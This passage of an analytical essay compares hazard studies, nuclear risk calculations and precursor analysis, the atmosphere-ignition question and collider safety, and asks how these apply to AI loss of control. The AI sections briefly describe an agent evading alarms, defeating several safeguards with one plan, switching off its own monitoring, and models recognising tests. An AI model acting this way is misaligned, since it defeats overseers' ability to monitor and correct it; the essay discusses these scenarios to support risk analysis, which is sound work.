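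The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, has run similar trials at several industrial sites. Two equally expert teams studied the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other had found.

Two teams can agree closely and still miss many hazards. As Caseley and colleagues acknowledge, the calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. If some hazards are easy to find, both teams will list them, and the lists will match however many difficult ones remain. Teams with similar training, who have heard about the same accidents, will probably also overlook the same hazards. An estimate of one missing hazard therefore applies only to hazards about as visible as those already listed, and a novel failure may be much harder to see.

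### What teams tend to miss

ICI devised HAZOP for large plants that run continuously in a steady state, and teams have often neglected other modes of operation. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operators in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*. Only some of the companies studied start-up, shutdown and maintenance separately, and the researchers considered some of the procedures deficient in this respect. This gap is serious because the accidents that Baybutt reviewed often involved non-routine work.

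Dividing a plant into nodes also makes it harder to notice dangers that involve several of them. Crawley describes an accident on an offshore platform where two water tanks shared a vent. The vent pipe sloped so that water could collect in it and briefly seal it. Air then could not get in to replace the water leaving one of the tanks, and the tank collapsed. After rejecting several explanations, the investigators ran a HAZOP on the drawings, which showed the slope, and one of the guide words led a team member to the answer. Yet Crawley thinks a HAZOP before the accident would probably not have found the problem. The team that found it had the advantage of knowing that a tank had collapsed.

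The results also depend on the team. Rushton and colleagues note that some guide words are so broad that teams struggle to cover them adequately. The same scenario often comes up under several guide words, which gives the team another chance to notice it but makes the meetings tedious. Crawley warns that mental fatigue can set in within five minutes, and that the leader should then stop the meeting. More experience does not reliably improve the results. In one of Suokas's case studies, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Mocellin and colleagues add that the formal structure of a HAZOP can mislead people into thinking they have covered everything.

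The Process Improvement Institute defends the method by arguing that most of these misses come from incomplete studies. By its account, 70% to 80% of major accidents happen during non-routine operations, yet more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited did not cover these operations properly. It says a competent team with good drawings and procedures will find nearly all the major accident scenarios in advance. When an accident does happen after such a study, the scenario is usually in the team's report.

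The consultancy has an interest in selling thorough HAZOPs, but Rushton's survey and the accidents Baybutt discusses both support its point about non-routine work. The deviation that the 1993 Texas City HAZOP left out, "more level", was also ordinary. The defence is much less reassuring for a new technology, because its conditions include expert team members and a good understanding of the process, which are hardest to get when nobody has run anything similar before.

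### Does HAZOP need earlier failures?

Guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" do not come from accidents and apply to any quantity in any design, so a team can use them to ask about a failure that has never happened. Crawley gives the example of a team that was studying plans in 1984 for drilling from the Clyde oil platform. The team realised that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal in a device that separates gas from drilling mud, so the seal was made deeper. In 2010 gas blew out the seal of a similar device on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico and escaped into the drilling area. Crawley believes that the Clyde team's findings, which included a flaw in another venting device, could have limited the damage there and possibly saved the rig.

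The team's answers depend much more on experience. An engineer suggests a stuck check valve as a cause of reverse flow because check valves have stuck before. Caseley and colleagues list incident reports, checklists and users' experience among the usual inputs to hazard identification. Crawley advises reading accident databases before the meetings and thinks teams spend too little time on past incidents. Suokas and Pyy recommended collecting operating experience to supplement the analyses engineers do at the design stage.

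Replacing the team's judgement with a fixed procedure has also proved difficult. Suokas attributed many of the omissions to the way analysts search, which is more like following rules of thumb than running an algorithm. Engineers have been developing software to automate HAZOP since the 1970s, but Taylor reports in *Automated HAZOP revisited* that it has not replaced the expensive manual approach.

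A HAZOP is also valid only for the design the team reviewed, so the bypass at Flixborough would have invalidated any earlier study of that part of the plant. The team also has to know the chemistry. If nobody realises that an impurity reacts violently with the reactor's contents, the guide word "as well as" will prompt the team to ask about impurities, but they will miss the danger. The information is often already published, as the Chemical Safety Board found for reactive chemicals, but in research laboratories it may not exist yet. Mocellin and colleagues think HAZOP may be less effective there for that reason, although they still recommend a simplified version for new processes.

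So HAZOP can work without an earlier accident at the plant, or even one of the same kind, as long as somebody knows how the plant's parts can fail. People can learn that from small failures that did little harm. This is a much weaker requirement than accident investigation has, so HAZOP is a reasonable defence against an unrecoverable accident caused by familiar faults, provided the team thinks of the right combination of faults.

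### Guide words for AI systems

It is hard to see how a team would divide a large AI model into nodes. Developers choose the model's structure and training data, and training then sets billions of internal numbers. Nobody can state what the designers intended a particular group of those numbers to do, so the team has no intended behavior to which it can apply "less" or "reverse". Developers can state an intent for the whole model, such as helping users and refusing dangerous requests, but that treats the model as a single node with an endless variety of inputs.

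Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against HAZOP for this sort of reason. They studied how an AI company could lose control of coding agents it uses internally. They argue that HAZOP assumes well-defined nodes with a clear design intent and does not deal with adversarial dynamics. A model with the wrong goal might look for a way around an alarm, unlike water in a cooling pipe. They chose STPA, which examines commands and feedback, along with two related methods.

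The objection is weaker for the equipment and procedures around a model. If a company requires an engineer to approve every change an AI agent makes to its software, a team can state what that step is meant to do and ask what would happen if the approval were missing, late or limited to part of the change.

Other researchers have tried to adapt the guide words to the AI itself. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) introduced new kinds of node and new guide words for machine learning, with autonomous underwater vehicles as the test case. In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (2025), Chambers, a scientist at Britain's workplace safety regulator, added guide words such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift" to assess a small self-driving vehicle that carries materials around a factory. An analyst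 who applies "misinterpretation" to the vehicle's sensors, for example, might see that it could take a shiny floor for open space and hit someone.

Chambers found that most of the AI-related hazards came from data and algorithms. The exercise also showed that engineers cannot assume safeguards fail independently, because the vehicle's AI and the software that checks it may have learned from similar data. Chambers presents the approach as a first step, suited to simple AI systems.

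The new guide words make the method more dependent on past failures. "Reverse" is a purely logical operation, but "drift" and "overconfidence" are names for faults that engineers have already seen in machine learning. These words will help a team find those faults in a new system, but it isn't clear that they will help it find a fault that nobody has named.

Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, kept mostly ordinary guide words but applied them to what a user expects of an assistive robot, asking how the robot might depart from it. This avoids having to state an intent for each part of the robot's software. In a pilot workshop, five participants identified several ethical hazards, including some missing from standard lists, such as the erosion of a user's confidence. They ran out of time before covering all the combinations, and they found the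 discussion after the guide words the most useful part. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much the guide words contributed. The approach could also miss dangers from a robot that behaves exactly as its user expects.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes using guide words to test people who make safety decisions. In its scenario, a fictional company is deciding whether to let an AI agent write software for robots that work alongside humans. The person responsible for the decision would have 90 minutes, without automated help, to examine the system using guide words such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed". To pass, they would have to find at least two new and credible reasons why the safety argument might fail. Barrett and colleagues have not yet tried the test.

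They also accept that nobody can list all the ways such an agent might fail, so they want to limit the possible harm without having to know which failure will occur, for instance with physical safeguards on the robots that work however capable the agent is. This resembles moving the trailers away from the refinery equipment at Texas City. It is sensible for a robot, which can injure people only through movements that engineers know how to restrict. But an agent that can also reach the company's other computers or the internet has many more ways to do harm, and a barrier around the robot would not block them.

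## Nuclear power: calculated accidents and near misses

A HAZOP team looks for ways a plant could fail but does not usually calculate how likely each one is. In the early 1970s, nuclear engineers set out to calculate the chance of a kind of accident that had not yet happened at any US commercial reactor. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, breaks an accident into a chain of smaller failures, estimates how often each one happens and combines the figures. It also draws on past failures, mostly pump and valve failures and human errors that a plant survives.

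### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission began the study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT. The commission promoted nuclear power, and its officials wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely, as the historian Tom Wellock recounts in *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC took over the project in 1975 and released the results that October as WASH-1400.

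The summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) reports that US reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. That record was weak evidence of a low risk, because reactors with a 1.5% yearly chance of melting their fuel would still have had a 5% chance of matching it. The study estimated the chance at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, 300 times lower. Experience with whole reactors could not support an estimate that low, so the study had to rely on calculation.

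Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it can melt if the cooling fails. The study examined two ways this could happen. A pipe or valve could let the cooling water escape. Alternatively, an event such as a power cut could require a shutdown, and the systems meant to stop the chain reaction or remove the heat could fail.

The analysts used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with an initial failure and works forward, branching according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backward to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. The analysts used fault trees to calculate the probabilities for the event tree's branches. This method lets them estimate how often a safety system fails, even if that system has never failed, as long as they know how often its parts fail.

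The study's figure implied one core melt every 200 years with 100 reactors running. The study estimated that its probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction. It also predicted that most core melts would harm almost nobody. It estimated that an accident killing 1,000 people at any of the 100 reactors was about as likely as a meteorite killing 1,000 people in a US city.

### Four failures in a row

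Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The pressure rises and a relief valve opens. The valve has a 0.01 chance of sticking open, which lets cooling water escape. There is a 0.1 chance that the operators fail to find and close off the leak. A backup pump should then replace the lost water, but it has a 0.01 chance of failing. The expected frequency of core damage by this path is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a million per year.

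The last figure might come from a small fault tree. The pump could fail to start (0.006), a valve in its pipe could be stuck shut (0.003), or the pump could have no power (0.001). Any one of these is enough to cause the failure, so their chances roughly add up to 0.01. Losing power might require two failures together, such as a dead grid connection (0.02) and a diesel generator that does not start (0.05). Those chances multiply to 0.001.

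| What has happened so far | How often | Chance that core damage follows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cooling fails | Once in 10 years | 1 in 100,000 |
| The relief valve also sticks | Once in 1,000 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| The operators also miss the leak | Once in 10,000 years | 1 in 100 |
| The backup pump also fails | Once in 1,000,000 years | Core damage |

Precursor analysis is based on the right-hand column. A precursor is an event that completes part of a known path to a serious accident. If the cooling fails and the valve sticks, the chance of core damage from that point is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000. The analysis uses this figure even if the operators then close off the leak and nobody is hurt. It is 100 times the risk from an ordinary loss of cooling, so the event is worth investigating.

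Precursors are also far more common than accidents. A hundred reactors like this one would have a stuck valve after a loss of cooling about once every ten years, but core damage by this path only once every 10,000 years. If a valve sticks every year instead, the industry will soon know that part of its calculation is wrong.

### When one cause produces two failures

Multiplying the chances in this way assumes that the operators' mistake and the pump's failure are independent. Suppose instead that a faulty reading leads the operators to believe the reactor has plenty of water. They overlook the leak, and in 30% of such cases they also switch off the backup pump because they think it is adding too much. Once they have overlooked the leak, the chance of losing the pump is about 0.31 instead of 0.01. The expected frequency of core damage rises to about one in 33,000 per year, roughly 30 times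 the original figure. The chance of core damage after a stuck valve rises from one in 1,000 to about 3%.

Routine tests of the pump would not reveal this. Nobody is confused about the water level during a test, so the pump would still start 99 times out of 100.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed how much damage a single cause can do. An engineer using a candle to check for air leaks around cables set them alight, and the fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems. Operators kept that reactor cool with pumps intended for other purposes. A calculation based only on the emergency equipment would have left out these pumps.

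### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study's figures so strongly that the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised event trees and fault trees and recommended using them more widely. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in them. They thought a factor of five was too small a margin of error and declined to offer another number.

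Their most striking example was the study's estimate of the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, all three will fail once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred has a shared cause that disables all the rods, all three will fail once in a million. The study multiplied these two estimates and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind." An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, 500 times higher.

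They also objected that the study had analysed only two reactors in detail and then extended the results to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty this added. They were unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study reported. On the other hand, the study did not allow for operators improvising, as they had at Browns Ferry, which would make its estimate too high.

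Even a reviewer that thought the Reactor Safety Study was too pessimistic agreed that it understated its uncertainty. The contractor Science Applications, Inc. judged in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the study's average estimate was probably 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too narrow.

The NRC accepted the Lewis findings and disowned the study's executive summary about two months before much of a reactor's core melted. In a statement quoted by the campaign group WISE International, the agency said it did "not regard as reliable" the study's overall estimate of accident risk.

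### Three Mile Island, and the warning from Davis-Besse

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light in the control room led the operators to believe that it had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators turned them down because a gauge suggested that the cooling system was too full, and their training had taught them to avoid overfilling it. More than two hours passed before anyone shut off the leak, and about half of the core melted.

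The accident involved a small leak of cooling water and operator error. Wellock notes that the Reactor Safety Study had identified both as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

The study also missed some important things. Neither of the two reactors it analysed was made by Babcock & Wilcox, which built the one at Three Mile Island. Its analysts mostly considered operators who forgot a step or did it wrongly, and paid little attention to operators who deliberately turned down working pumps because they misunderstood the situation. That misunderstanding also linked two failures that the study would have tended to treat separately. The study was too pessimistic, however, about the building around the reactor. According to its summary,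 this building would eventually fail if the core melted, but the one at Three Mile Island held.

Eighteen months earlier, almost the same thing had happened at Davis-Besse in Ohio, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor. On 24 September 1977, a false signal cut the water supply to a steam generator. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at only about 9% of full power, the operators found and isolated the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the core was unharmed.

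People had noticed, reported and understood the near miss. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, later described how an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues in early 1978 that operators might make the same mistake at full power and damage the fuel. The engineer wanted the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but others there raised questions about the proposed wording, the matter stalled, and the instructions had not gone out by the time of the accident. As at Texas City, a known lesson did not reach the people who needed it.

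Precursor analysts later rated the Davis-Besse event at one in 1,000, the same as the stuck valve in the example above. That figure would have given an official in 1977 a reason to treat the event as urgent. The rating still looks low in hindsight. Operators at both plants had similar training and turned down the pumps, so the chance of that mistake was probably well above one in ten.

### Rating near misses since 1979

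The Lewis review had recommended analysing precursors in the same way that the Reactor Safety Study analysed hypothetical accidents. After Three Mile Island, an NRC inquiry called for a systematic evaluation of operating experience across the industry. The NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in response to both.

Plant owners must report certain failures and shutdowns. Contractors screen the reports, and analysts then use a computer model of the plant to calculate how likely the event was to lead to core damage. If the reactor had to shut down, they calculate the chance of core damage from that point. If a safety system was out of order but nothing else happened, they calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage while the fault lasted. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, an event is generally a precursor if the result is at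 least one in a million, an important precursor if it is at least one in 10,000 and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. The lowest threshold is higher for some shutdowns, to screen out routine ones.

The programme has also rated events from before it existed. Of the 57 significant precursors on its list, 36 happened before the Three Mile Island accident. The ratings of those 36 add up to about 0.95, so if they had all happened again with the same starting conditions, analysts would have expected about one of them to damage a core. By contrast, the Reactor Safety Study's rate implies only 0.025 accidents in 500 reactor-years.

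This sum is crude. The Browns Ferry fire, rated at 0.4, and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California, rated at 0.3, account for most of it. The NRC says the simpler calculations it used until 1992 may have overestimated the risk of some events, though it thinks it undercounted precursors in the 1970s and 1980s. Still, the near misses suggested a much higher risk than the study's summary did, and nobody was adding them up.

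Only 21 significant precursors have happened since. The latest was in 2002, again at Davis-Besse, where inspectors found cracked nozzles and damage to the lid of the reactor vessel. The plant accounts for seven of the 57 entries.

The programme still publishes annual results, most recently in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026). For 2024, the programme reviewed 165 event reports, screened out 141 and analysed the other 24, of which nine were precursors. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists a tenth, a failed diesel generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. The owner had not filed an event report, but the NRC knew of the failure from an inspection.

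The 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 were the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both involving a loss of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so the number of events is a poor measure of how dangerous they were. Sixteen precursors in the latest three years involved failed emergency diesel generators, which equals the programme's record. The analysts found no new ways for components to fail.

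The decline since the 1970s is encouraging, and the NRC credits its own initiatives and those of plant owners. But precursor analysis was only one of many changes after Three Mile Island, so we cannot tell from the figures how many accidents it prevented. Risk assessment recovered quickly. Wellock reports that by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing, new designs and inspection priorities.

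### What the calculation needs

Engineers can estimate the risk of a nuclear accident without having had one because they know a good deal about how it would happen. A large release of radioactivity requires melted fuel, and fuel melts only if it loses cooling or produces too much heat, which greatly narrows the search for possible accident paths. The Reactor Safety Study acknowledged, however, that it could not prove it had considered every important path. Lewis and colleagues wrote that a complete set of event trees and fault trees is impossible in principle. The calculated risk therefore leaves out any path the analysts overlooked, however dangerous it is.

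Engineers also need failure data for the parts. Pumps and valves fail often enough to supply it, but the data may come from milder conditions than an accident would create. Where data is missing, analysts have to use judgement. Lewis and colleagues accepted this for familiar events and compared it to setting odds at a racetrack, which experienced people do quite accurately. They were warier about events nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel.

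Finally, someone has to notice the near misses and recognise which accident path each belongs to, because a stuck valve that hasn't been linked to one is treated only as a repair.

Deciding how much to trust a very small calculated probability is probably the hardest problem for an accident that must never happen even once. Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the chance of a meltdown was well below the limit set by experience. I think that is too pessimistic about ranking dangers, where the method has done well. For example, the study found that a check valve problem was the largest contributor to the risk at one type of reactor, and owners had fixed it by 1978. But his doubt is a fair objection to treating a calculated chance of one in a million as permission to take the risk. The calculation may leave out a path to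 the accident or contain a mistake, and either could easily be more likely than one in a million.

### Calculating the risk from AI

Researchers have recently tried something similar for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews these attempts and reports on a workshop with 22 experts. Several of its authors also developed the methods it reviews.

In 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues proposed a method similar to an event tree. Analysts choose a scenario, such as a cyberattack, and estimate how often attackers try it, how likely they are to complete each step and how much damage they would do. They begin with historical data for attacks without AI. Experts then use AI models' test scores to estimate how much AI changes each figure, and a computer simulation combines the estimates into a range of expected yearly damage. The team also tried using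 language models in place of human experts. A companion study of cyberattacks found that AI increased the risk across attack types, sometimes by making attackers more capable and sometimes by letting them attack more often.

Another team, led by Anna Katariina Wisakanto, adapted nuclear risk assessment without trying to produce exact probabilities. Their assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the outside world, trace how each could lead to harm, and assign the risk to a broad band. A broad band reflects the lack of data better than a predicted rate does, but it is harder to check against events.

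Jackson and colleagues think nuclear methods need considerable adaptation, because engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor fails, and nobody can yet do this for a general-purpose AI system. They describe several other obstacles:

- Researchers do not agree on what structure a risk model should have, so two teams studying the same danger may produce results that are difficult to compare.
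- Incident records are biased and often lack detail about what the AI system did.
- Test scores show whether a model has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Models may also recognise that they are in a test.
- Most current models assume that their quantities are independent, which is rarely justified. Five quantities can be linked in ten different pairs, and ten quantities in 45.

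*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes a field that lacks a stable scientific consensus and has made comparatively little use of established risk analysis methods.

Most of this work concerns people misusing AI, and loss of control is harder to assess. Murray's method can use past cyberattacks as a baseline, although Jackson and colleagues expect attacks that did not involve AI to become harder to find. There is no comparable record of AI systems escaping human control and causing a catastrophe, and no agreed sequence of steps that would lead to one. Analysts could still ask experts for probabilities, but the experts would have little to calibrate them against. The Lewis group worried about this kind of judgement.

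Assuming that safeguards fail independently would also be especially risky with AI. Suppose a company has three safeguards against a misbehaving AI agent, and each fails to stop it once in 100 tests. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But an agent trying to get past them may have a single plan for defeating all three, and two monitors built from similar models may miss the same misbehavior.

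Precursor analysis may carry over to AI better, because it can start from events that companies survive. If an agent switches off its own monitoring and an engineer happens to catch it, the company can investigate what happened and which safeguards remained. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents once it takes effect in January 2027, which may reveal some of these events. But without an agreed account of how such an event could lead to a loss of control, analysts cannot tell whether the remaining chance of disaster was one in ten or one in a million, so they cannot identify which incidents were near misses as serious as Davis-Besse.

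## Whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere: a risk settled by calculation

Nuclear engineers can check their calculations against near misses. The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb had to consider an accident that would have come without near misses and killed everyone. In 1942 one of them asked whether the explosion might start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the planet. The only full test was to explode a bomb, so they had to rely on calculation, and they got the answer right. Nine years after the first explosion, weapons designers from the same laboratory got another calculation about nuclear reactions badly wrong.

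### How the worry arose

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb also uses fusion, the joining of light nuclei. In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss using the heat of an atomic bomb to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the same heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at Los Alamos, described the discussion in a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

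Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the train to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, a senior physicist. The two decided they needed more experiments to rule out the danger, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Teller recalled in a Web of Stories interview that Compton treated the worry as one of the main arguments for setting up a separate laboratory.

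Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react and found it extremely unlikely. Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted this. At Los Alamos, Teller asked Emil Konopinski to examine the problem in more detail. Bethe considered it settled well before the first test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets that morning on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe worried only that a part he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

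The evidence was weaker than Bethe's confidence suggests. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not strictly call ignition impossible. In a letter to Fermi that October, Teller said the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

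Probably no one calculated the odds of igniting the atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had put them at slightly less than one in three million. The magazine Nautilus gives the figure as three in a million and questions how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of the quotations match Compton's memoir almost word for word. Bethe, who thought Buck had misunderstood, wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

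### Why the air does not burn

A wood fire spreads only if the burning wood heats the next piece faster than the heat escapes. Nitrogen fusing in the air would have to do the same. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other because they all carry a positive charge, so they fuse only when the air is hot enough for them to collide very fast. At such temperatures, electrons break free of their atoms and give off X-rays as they pass close to nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy away. If the hot air loses energy this way faster than fusion supplies it, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

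In August 1946, a year after Trinity, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out this argument in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. They calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. At a safety factor of 1.6, for example, the air radiates 160 units of energy for every 100 that fusion releases.

Where they did not know a number, they deliberately chose one that exaggerated the danger:

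- They assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most energy that two nitrogen nuclei were likely to yield.
- They assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they touched. In one version of the calculation, they even ignored the repulsion that keeps slower nuclei apart.
- They assumed that all the energy from fusion stayed where the reaction happened.

Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The safety factor shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly 116 billion degrees Celsius. The report's abstract, quoted in Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, calls this decline disquieting. Wiescher and Langanke write that a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees.

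The fireball would also have to be large, or the products of fusion would escape before heating it. LA-602 gives a radius of 57 metres. By the report's figures, heating that much air to 10 MeV would take more than 20,000 megatons (the energy of 20 billion tons of TNT), about a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb. As X-rays left a fireball that large, they would also take energy from the hot electrons, a further loss that the factor of 1.6 does not include.

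Yet at the end of the report, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote that they could not exclude some more complicated way for the air to burn. They added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They wanted further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

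Some of that work followed in the 1950s, when physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee used a new accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the government wanted to know. The nuclei fused less often than LA-602 had assumed. An accelerator collides only a few nuclei at a time, so the physicists could measure the fusion rate without any danger. But the machine only started running in 1952, seven years after the test for which the rate mattered most.

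### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* records that the laboratory's scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

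The bomb's fuel contained lithium, which neutrons can turn into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Lithium has two main forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that the designers expected only lithium-6 to contribute. But lithium-7 also produced tritium, and it supplied more of the energy than lithium-6 did.

Physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) reports that a journal published an estimate for one way of making tritium from it on the day of the test, and that the estimate was about seven times too low. Los Alamos had a new estimate by July. The scientists learned from this accident quickly, but only because it was survivable.

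Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, compares the two calculations and is glad that the physicists made their mistake about lithium and not about nitrogen. Luck may have played some part, but LA-602 also calculated a worst case, whereas the Castle Bravo prediction was a best guess. A sevenfold error in the fusion rate would have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6, but LA-602 had already assumed that nearly every contact between nuclei caused a reaction, and no bomb could heat the air to anywhere near 10 MeV.

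A worst-case calculation for one reaction does not rule out danger from another that nobody has considered, which is roughly how the Castle Bravo prediction failed. LA-602 was less exposed to this mistake because air contains few elements. It checked the main alternatives, including hydrogen from steam over the ocean, and found them less dangerous than nitrogen.

Ord is less forgiving. The weapons designers had spent longer on the Castle Bravo calculation and knew more about fusion by then, but still made a major error. Ord thinks the chance of such an error in the atmosphere calculation should have been below 1%, and doubts that it was. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the scientists wanted the bomb to work. Ord suggests the project could have asked one team to make the strongest case against the test and another to analyse the danger independently. Both were feasible even in wartime,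 and an independent team might have noticed a missing reaction.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this concern into a formula. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, their figure holds only if their argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then:

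P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The total risk is the chance that the experts are right times the risk if they are right, plus the chance that they are wrong times the risk if they are wrong.

Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The possibility of a flaw adds 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, so the overall risk is about 10,000 times the reported figure. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion, or even zero, as in Bethe's "simply impossible", would hardly change the total because the risk from a possible flaw would stay the same.

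The table shows how the total depends on the other two numbers when the reported risk is one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 90 million |

The second row is Ord and colleagues' own example. The third row shows what a second argument could add if the two arguments were completely independent and each had a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed.

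One in 1,000 is not an especially pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Studies suggest that hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although the sums are simple and lives depend on them. An argument can also fail because its model leaves something out, as at Castle Bravo, or because the underlying theory is incomplete. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces additional heat.

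The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little idea what it should be for particle accelerators, and the 1% in the example is only an assumption. For the atmosphere, the true figure was probably far lower. Physicists later found that deuterium, which fuses much more readily than nitrogen, is very hard to ignite with an atomic bomb, so the air would probably not have burned even if LA-602 had contained a mistake. They could not have relied on this in 1942, when they expected deuterium to ignite easily.

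### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

Before the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, started up in 2008, some people feared that its high-energy proton collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Critics of an earlier American collider had worried about "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched into more of itself.

Physicists could argue that the collider was safe without predicting exactly what it would produce. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can reach. If such collisions destroyed planets or stars, astronomers should see the damage.

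The comparison has a weakness. Anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas two beams meeting head-on could leave something slow enough to stay. A 2008 safety study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano dealt with this in three steps, which Ord and colleagues describe:

1. Several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once.
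2. If it did not evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth is still here.
3. If it somehow lost its charge too, it would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or grow fast enough to destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars. These very dense stars would trap even fast black holes, yet astronomers see old ones.

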